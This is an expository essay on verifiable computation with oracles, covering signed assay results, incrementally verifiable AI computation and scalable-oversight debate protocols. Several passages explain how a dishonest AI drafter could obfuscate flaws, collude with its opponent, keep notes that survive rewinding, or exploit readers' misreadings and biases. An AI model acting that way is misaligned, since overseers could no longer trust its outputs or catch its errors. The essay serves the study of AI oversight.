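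The proof uses a table with 2^m rows and m columns. Each row stands for a molecule with an m-bit description, and each column stands for a test. An entry is 0 if the molecule passes the test and 1 if it fails. Each entry is set by an independent fair coin toss. The prover claims that some row contains only zeros, and the witness is the label of that row. Any particular row is all zeros with probability 2^−m, so a table with 2^m rows has one such row on average. When m is large, about 37 per cent of tables have none.

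The smallest useful example has m = 3. In the real results in the table below, no molecule passes all three tests. A cheating prover picks molecule 101 and pretends it passed the second test.

| Molecule | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real results | 101 | 011 | 110 | 001 | 100 | 010 | 111 | 011 |
| Altered results | 101 | 011 | 110 | 001 | 100 | 000 | 111 | 011 |

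The cheating prover runs the honest prover's program on the altered results, while the verifier can query only the real ones. The verifier has to reject because the claim is false, but it would have to accept if the altered results were real, since the claim would then be true. The prover's messages are the same in both cases, and so are all the test results except those for molecule 101. The verifier can therefore decide correctly in both cases only if it asks about molecule 101.

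The verifier has to name a molecule to ask about it. With eight rows, it could test them all. With m = 100 and only one passing row, a verifier that tests a billion random rows has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of finding it. So when the claim is true and the prover is honest, the verifier must work out from the prover's messages which row to test, which reveals the secret. No simulator could produce a record of such an exchange, because it would have to find the row without the prover's help.

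For large m, three probabilities must add up to at least 0.36: that the protocol rejects a true claim, that it accepts a false one, and that the verifier can recover a passing molecule. If each error has a probability of 1 per cent, the verifier can recover a molecule in at least 34 per cent of random tables. The proof counts only tables with exactly one passing molecule. These make up about 37 per cent of random tables, so the verifier can recover the molecule in more than nine-tenths of them.

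This rules out zero-knowledge protocols and also any protocol that lets the verifier learn half of the molecule's description but must protect the rest. Adding a second prover to argue against the first, as in debate, does not help.

The colouring protocol avoids this problem because the verifier can check an opened edge by comparing two colours, which requires no outside information. The verifier can check a test result only by repeating the test, and requesting the test reveals the molecule.

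### How a real assay differs from a random oracle

In the random-oracle model, anyone can look up a result, the result never changes, and nobody can predict it from other results. Real assays meet none of these conditions exactly. Similar molecules often behave similarly, so a chemist may be able to roughly predict a result before running the test. If a public formula predicted the results perfectly, D could use the formula instead of the assay, and the prover could give an ordinary zero-knowledge proof.

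The theorem therefore rules out a protocol that works for every oracle, but a private protocol for some particular assay may still exist. Chang and colleagues refuted the random oracle hypothesis, which held that whatever is true for almost all oracles is also true without an oracle. Their counterexample was IP = PSPACE, which is true without an oracle but false with almost any oracle. Results about random oracles therefore call for caution, because structure that a random oracle lacks can make a great difference.

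Someone would still have to find that structure and show that it is reliable. People usually pay for an assay because they can't predict the result well enough, so the model is roughly accurate in that respect.

Noise makes assays harder to deal with in practice than in the model. If each test wrongly reports a failure 5 per cent of the time, a molecule that should pass all 20 tests will appear to fail at least one in 64 per cent of attempts. So the prover and verifier must first agree on what counts as an overall pass, for example passing at least 17 of the 20 tests.

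### Signed results

Both impossibility proofs depend on the verifier having no way to check a result except by asking for it. A laboratory can change this by attaching to each result a digital signature that covers the molecule, the test and the result together. The laboratory signs with a secret key and publishes a matching verification key. Anyone can then check a signature, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a new one.

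Chiesa and colleagues use signatures in the following protocol.

1. The prover gets signed results for its molecule from the laboratory.
2. It runs D on these results and records every query, answer and signature.
3. It proves in zero knowledge that it has a molecule and a record for which D accepts and every signature is valid.

Sending the record itself would also convince the verifier, but it would reveal the molecule. The claim in step 3 no longer involves a black box, because checking a record's signature with the verification key is an ordinary computation. It is therefore an NP claim, and the prover can keep the molecule hidden by using a version of Kilian's protocol based on a zero-knowledge PCP. The verifier needs no test results of its own, and its work grows only slowly with D's running time.

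The prover must show that it knows a record, not just that one exists, because a valid signature on a false result may well exist even though nobody has found it. As in Schnorr's protocol, knowing the record means that an extractor could recover it from the prover. If the claim is false, the record must contain a signature that the laboratory never issued, so the cheater must be able to forge signatures. In the simplest version, a cheater might pass one session with probability about three quarters. The probability of passing all of 128 sessions is about one in 10¹⁶, provided the cryptography is secure.

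The protocol is an argument, and it assumes that nobody can forge signatures or find two inputs with the same hash. Designers can build signatures from hash functions alone, so the laboratory doesn't have to use the elliptic-curve signatures that the NSA wants organisations to replace.

The partner now needs to trust the prover less but the laboratory more, relying on the laboratory to sign only genuine results and to protect its signing key. The molecule's owner relies on the laboratory to keep the structure secret, because the laboratory sees every query. Chiesa and colleagues suggest that when the oracle is a database, trusted hardware could look up and sign the answers. When the oracle is a physician, the physician would sign their own judgments.

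Real laboratories would also need rules that the mathematical model leaves out. In the model, repeating a query always gives the same answer, but a noisy assay can give different results for the same molecule. The owner could therefore repeat a failed test until it passed and leave the failures out of the record. A molecule that passes 10 per cent of the time has an 88 per cent chance of passing at least once in 20 runs. The laboratory could number each molecule's runs and include the number in each signed result, so that D could insist on seeing all of them. It would have to confirm, too, that the sample has the structure named in the record. Otherwise the owner could submit a well-tested drug under another molecule's name.

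### Proofs for long computations

An AI agent might work on a problem for weeks, consulting databases, laboratories and people. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, show how it could maintain a short proof that every step so far was correct. The agent updates the proof after each step, without storing or repeating earlier steps.

When the sources sign their answers, the proof also covers the signatures. Suppose an agent claims to have reached a state that true answers could not have led to. It began in a correct state, so at some step it must have moved from a possible state to an impossible one. That step either broke the rules of the program, which the proof system is designed to catch, or used a false answer with a forged signature that passed as valid.

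Anyone with the verification key can check the proof without querying the sources, so an auditor could check it even after a database had closed. In the most favourable case, the proof's length depends on the logarithm of the number of steps. That logarithm only doubles, from about 20 to 40, when the number of steps grows from a million to a trillion. If the computation uses a secret witness, such as the molecule, the length also grows with the amount of memory used. The method assumes that learning with errors, a problem closely related to lattices, is hard to solve.

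Goldwasser and Kalai also have a version for unsigned answers, but it works only for conclusions that hold even if some answers are wrong. The verifier must keep a secret key that hides which answers it will check, so no one without the key can verify the proof.

### Where the data come from

After the signed protocol, the partner has very good reason to believe that the laboratory signed passing results for a molecule the prover knows. It has not learned the molecule's structure or why it binds. If the laboratory's instrument was badly calibrated, the molecule might not work even though every signature is valid and the proof is sound. Similarly, a physician's signature shows that the physician judged an employee fit to work at heights, but the physician may be wrong.

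The kernels that checked the Riemann hypothesis needed only the axioms and the exported proof, not measurements. For an empirical claim, a protocol can certify that the reported data imply the conclusion, but the data must come from the verifier's own tests or from someone the verifier trusts. Even if an AI system designed a better experiment than any chemist could, or found a pattern in the results that people had missed, the partner would still need a reason to believe the results.

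A partner that doubts one laboratory can ask for signatures from two. A faulty instrument is then more likely to be noticed, and a dishonest laboratory would need an accomplice. But each extra laboratory learns the molecule's structure, which makes the owner's secret harder to keep.

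## A contract judged by human readers

People have to judge whether a contract does what the client wants, because no laboratory test can measure it. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) consider an AI system that drafts a long legal contract in which every passage needs human judgment. Small mistakes can be expensive, and one of their examples is a misplaced comma that cost the US government $38.4 million. Having experts read each draft in full would take far too long if developers wanted to train the system on thousands of drafts.

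Human readers are an oracle, like the assay, so a single prover can't make it fast to check every claim about what they would say. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this limit by adding a second prover that argues against the first.

### How an opponent helps the verifier

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method, called debate, in 2018. Two provers argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question, and the verifier settles one small point and declares a winner. One prover's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

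Suppose one prover claims that White can force a win from some chess position, and the other denies it. They play the game out, with the first prover as White, and the verifier checks the moves and the final position. Whichever prover is right will win the debate if it plays perfectly. Every claim in PSPACE translates into a game like this, so debate can settle all of them.

Chen and colleagues point out that this remains true when the game depends on an oracle. Unlike sum-check, debate requires the verifier only to ask the oracle an ordinary question about how the game ended. But an honest prover may need exponential time to play perfectly.

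### A dispute over one clause

Doubly efficient debate requires much less work from the honest prover. It applies to questions that people could settle by following a plan, given enough time. For a contract with 1,000 clauses, the plan might be to ask a reader whether each clause carries out the client's instructions, and to approve the contract only if every answer is yes. In this example, the drafter is the prover that defends the contract, and the critic is its opponent.

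1. The drafter writes a full record of the review. For each clause, it lists the passages a reader would need and the answer a reader would give.
2. The critic names one entry that it says is wrong.
3. The verifier shows a human reader that clause and the passages it depends on, and asks the question.
4. If the reader's answer matches the record, the drafter wins. Otherwise the critic wins.

Suppose the client wanted buyers to be able to cancel until the goods leave the warehouse. Clause 412 lets them cancel "at any time before dispatch", and the drafter recorded that a reader would approve. The critic picks this entry and points to clause 7, which defines dispatch as the moment the seller accepts the order. A reader who sees both clauses disapproves, and the critic wins. If the critic had attacked a sound clause, the reader would have agreed with the record and the drafter would have won.

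If the record ends in a wrong approval of the contract, at least one of its entries must be wrong, and an honest critic can always point to it. The verifier needs one human judgment, whether the contract has 1,000 clauses or a million. If following the plan takes T steps, the honest prover needs about T log T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

If a reviewer could follow the plan while keeping only short notes, the drafter doesn't have to present the whole record. The drafter states what would be in the notes halfway through, and the critic chooses the half it thinks contains a mistake. They repeat this on the chosen half until one step is left, which takes about 20 rounds for a million steps.

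If the critic wins, the reader knows why the contract fails and could look for other definitions that cancel a right. But if the contract passes, the reader has seen one sound clause and knows almost nothing about the other 999.

Human readers take part only while developers train the provers. When people later use the system, they accept the drafter's contract unless the critic points out a flaw. Their confidence depends on the critic still pointing out flaws when no human is judging.

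### When readers give different answers

People often read the same clause differently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat a judgment as the answer of a person picked at random, and the drafter has to state the probability that this person would say yes to each question. The two provers then generate a random number together, which determines the answer used in the simulated review. If the critic disputes a stated probability, it stops the debate and the verifier polls real readers. For example, if the drafter states that 90 per cent of readers would approve clause 412 and only 30 per cent of a large sample do, the critic wins.

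The verifier must sample a number of judgments proportional to K², where K measures how sensitive the plan is to small errors in these probabilities. If none of them changes by more than δ, the chance of approval must change by less than Kδ. K is small when the plan uses readers' average opinion, but very large when it depends on whether an odd number of readers would say yes, because one changed answer reverses the result.

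The contract plan is sensitive too. If it asks one reader about each of 1,000 clauses and requires all 1,000 approvals, K is about 1,000 when readers nearly always approve. K² is then a million, so reading the whole contract would take less work. Asking 11 readers about each clause and following the majority reduces K to about 6 if the readers agree with one another. This makes the simulated review 11 times longer, but the provers do the extra work.

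These figures leave out a constant factor, which is so large in the published protocol that the verifier would have to poll about 20 million readers about the disputed clause even when K is 1. The correct side is also guaranteed only a 60 per cent chance of winning each debate, so the verifier has to hold many debates and follow the majority. The theorem shows that the number of judgments need not grow with the length of the contract, but a practical version would need much tighter estimates.

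### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate works only if one prover is honest and able enough to win. The contract could pass because two copies of the same model both overlook the definition in clause 7, or because both provers prefer that it pass. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* objects that people need oversight most when they don't know whether they can trust any model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei noted that debate depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute.

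Doubly efficient debate also requires the full written record, which could be far longer than the contract. A recursive debate avoids this by having the drafter divide its claim into a few subclaims. The critic picks one to dispute, and they repeat the process until a subclaim is small enough for a reader to judge. In 2020 Beth Barnes described a weakness of this method, called the obfuscated arguments problem, which had appeared in experiments. A dishonest drafter can divide a false claim so that neither side can tell which part is false.

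Suppose a number N is the product of two large secret primes, and a prover claims that N is prime. The prover divides the numbers between 1 and N into ten ranges and makes ten subclaims, each saying that one range contains no divisor of N. Its opponent can run the Miller–Rabin test and be practically certain that the original claim is false. But to identify a false subclaim, the opponent would have to find a range that contains a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer.

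A contract can hide a flaw in the same way. A thousand clauses form about 166 million groups of three, and the drafter could claim that no group creates a loophole. The critic may have good reason to think such a large contract has a loophole but be unable to find it.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) respond by giving the opponent an easier task. The opponent becomes an estimator that only has to assign a probability to each subclaim.

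1. The prover divides its claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for them.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process with that subclaim, until a human reader can settle it.

The prover scores only when it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error, and it scores more when the error is larger. It can also score in earlier rounds if the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims are inconsistent with the one it gave for the main claim.

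Suppose both sides can only guess which of the ten ranges in the example contains the smaller factor. The estimator gives each range a 10 per cent chance. The range the prover picks probably contains no factor, so the estimate is wrong by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error falls to 0.01. A lying prover therefore gains almost nothing, even though nobody has found the factor.

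An honest prover needs to know the answers to its subclaims, and its argument must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug are favourable, and the conclusion is that a majority are. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 4. If a contract is good only when all 1,000 clauses are good, a mistake about a single clause can overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 1,000.

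If the prover can find only unstable arguments for a claim, the protocol rejects the claim even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't tell true claims from false ones in such cases. The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that grows very quickly with the number of subclaims. One part of that factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so the prover can introduce only a few at a time.

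The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the estimator could still lose on a particular contract. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but constructing it by the proof's method would require knowing the true answers, so developers would have to find one by ordinary training. A version from July 2026 corrects an error in the original definition of stability that had invalidated the main theorem.

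*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol that works for each individual question. The drafter states an answer to every subclaim, and loses if the critic shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in these answers. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters to the conclusion. The critic doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

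With d rounds of subclaims, this exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. If ρ is 4 and there are three rounds, the probability is at least 1/64, so about 880 debates reduce the chance of missing a false claim to one in a million. If each claim has 99 subclaims, checking every subclaim in the third round would take about 970,000 judgments.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if the critic and verifier can learn about human judgments only by asking for them. For the contract with 1,000 essential clauses, the critic and verifier together need on the order of 1,000 answers. This limit also applies to doubly efficient debate, which spares the human readers but still requires the critic to go through the whole record and predict what readers would say.

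### Checking without a critic

In 2026 researchers also found ways to check some of these claims with a single prover that may be dishonest. Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. In their most efficient protocol, the drafter uses a hash tree to commit to every question in the review and its answer, then gives a succinct argument that these answers lead to approval. The verifier then opens about 1/ε entries at random and asks human readers the same questions.

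Suppose the client wants at least 800 of the 1,000 clauses to be in plain language. The verifier can allow for some false answers by asking for a record that shows at least 900. If fewer than 800 clauses qualify, more than 100 of the answers must be false. Checking 44 entries at random will then expose at least one false answer about 99 per cent of the time. For a contract with 100,000 clauses and the same percentages, 44 checks would still be enough. However, a contract with 850 plain clauses meets the client's requirement, but its drafter can't pass honestly.

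Now suppose the client needs every clause to be safe, and one clause gives away all the client's patents. The drafter has to falsify only one answer, and 44 random checks would miss it more than 95 per cent of the time. To find it 99 per cent of the time, the verifier would have to check 990 clauses.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people and following the majority, can make many tasks robust. This protects against occasional misreadings, but it doesn't help find the patent clause. If the review asks 11 readers about each clause, the drafter must falsify at least 6 of the 11,000 answers to change the majority on that clause. The verifier would need to check about 5,900 answers for a 99 per cent chance of finding a false one, while asking one reader about every clause would take only 1,000 judgments.

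This protocol uses a hash tree, so it is only an argument. Chen and colleagues also have a version that is sound against any prover, but the verifier must do more work. This version also needs more human judgments when some questions depend on the answers to earlier ones.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* avoids cryptography in cases where the verifier controls the computer that runs the prover. After the model has worked out its record, the verifier saves a snapshot of the model and asks for one entry, then restores the snapshot and asks for another. As with a PCP, no answer can depend on the other questions, so the proof is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. The guarantee fails if the model can keep notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset. A customer who can only send messages to a model on someone else's computer can't use this method.

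The same paper reports an experiment in recognising handwritten digits. The oracle was a small program that guessed a digit from six visible pixels, and the computation took a majority vote over up to 67 million guesses. The verifier made about 76 queries, however large the vote. For the largest votes, the verifier took about an eighth as long as direct calculation would, while the prover took about 60 times as long. A majority vote is an especially favourable case, and the experiment used no human readers.

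| Method | Human judgments | If one bad clause ruins the contract | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly efficient debate | A fixed number, if readers' answers don't vary | The critic can point to it | An honest, able critic and a full record |
| Prover–estimator debate, or Li and colleagues' version | Proportional to ρᵈ over many debates | The drafter may lose even with a sound contract | An honest opponent and a stable argument |
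| Single prover, with a hash tree or rewinding | Proportional to 1/ε | The verifier must check nearly every clause | A robust claim, and either secure hashing or control of the prover's memory |

The single-prover methods suit claims about a contract's overall quality. A client worried about one fatal clause needs either a critic that can find it or someone to read the whole contract.

### What approval means

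Even if every assumption holds, these protocols certify only that a defined procedure using these readers would approve the contract. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore lists good human input as a separate requirement, alongside a solution to obfuscated arguments. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) leaves "fuzzy" tasks, which no program can score, for future work, although it predicts that oversight will be most valuable there.

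Many contracts use vague terms, such as a promise to repair faults "promptly". Suppose 55 per cent of readers think ten days is prompt. A majority vote would give the answer as yes, but the client may most need to know that nearly half of readers disagree. The protocol for varying answers can reveal this split if someone asks for the percentages. It can't show how a court would interpret the word, or whether the parties left it vague on purpose because they couldn't agree on a deadline.

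Readers can also share a mistake. If 80 per cent of them misread a double negative, a majority of 11 independent readers will get it wrong about 99 per cent of the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) warns that advanced AI systems may learn to exploit people's prior beliefs, intuitions and biases. Its main finding gives some hope, because a good argument can sometimes lead people to correct a mistake. But the theory of debate defines the readers' answer as correct, so a critic that correctly explains the double negative still loses if it fails to persuade them. In 2024 Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate could still work if readers were wrong about some questions.

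Some mistakes come from missing facts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that an AI system's main advantage over people may come more from what it has learned about the world than from its computing power. For example, readers may approve a clause requiring delivery through a certain port every January because they don't know that the port freezes in winter. The critic can tell them, but they need a reason to believe the critic, such as a signed record from the port.

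Disagreements about values are harder, because extra facts may not resolve them. Suppose 90 per cent of employers and 30 per cent of employees think it is fair to stop staff from joining a competitor for a year. A panel with equal numbers of each would approve the clause by 60 per cent to 40. If a quarter of the panel were employers, it would reject it by 55 per cent to 45. The protocol can correctly certify either result, but someone has to choose the panel's makeup first.

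Someone also has to turn "a good contract" into a list of questions and a rule for combining the answers. A contract may be clear, lawful and faithful to the client's instructions, yet so harsh that the supplier never works with the client again. If none of the questions covers harshness, it won't affect the result. Mathematicians can compare a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis with a statement they already agree on, but there is no such statement of what makes a contract good.

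*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* describes the field's usual assumption that a function encodes people's true preferences and is hard for them to compute but easy for an AI system. This assumption fits a client who knows what they want but has no time to check 1,000 clauses. It fits less well if the client would change their mind after seeing what the contract leads to, or would answer differently if the questions came in another order.

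The need for efficient checking can also distort the definition of a good contract. Checking a claim that most clauses are good takes 44 judgments, but checking that none is disastrous takes nearly 1,000. A developer who wants to save readers' time therefore has a reason to define a good contract by its average quality, even if the client cares most about its worst clause.

### Whether human institutions do any better

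The best reply is that people already use defined procedures to settle questions like these. A guilty verdict means that a jury was convinced after following certain rules, but it doesn't prove that the defendant committed the crime. A law firm may treat a contract as finished once a senior partner approves it. Neither the court nor the firm has a complete definition of justice or of a good contract. A debate would improve on the firm's procedure if it put the same questions to equally good readers and covered clauses that a busy partner would skip.

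This fairly answers anyone who rejects debate because its readers are fallible, since the realistic alternative is also a fallible reader. But reviewers in human institutions can change the question they were given. A partner who reads a contract may notice a problem that isn't on any checklist, and an appeal court can decide that the trial used the wrong rule. The reader in a debate sees one entry and answers the question that comes with it.

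Doubly efficient debate can allow some of this flexibility. The client can ask the drafter to propose a plan for judging the contract and to justify each step. The critic can then attack the plan as well as the clauses, for example by arguing that the plan ignores the client's relationship with the supplier. Readers would decide whether that objection is right, so this helps with omissions they recognise once someone points them out. It doesn't help with mistakes they would all make, or with deciding whose values the client should use.

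The people who try to mislead a court or a partner also have roughly human abilities, and each of them gets few attempts. An AI drafter trained on thousands of readers' answers could discover which phrases people often misread and use them in every contract. Whether debate improves on a partner's approval therefore depends partly on how easily an AI system can mislead its readers. Experiments with people could measure this, but the theorems can't, because they define correctness by the readers' answers.
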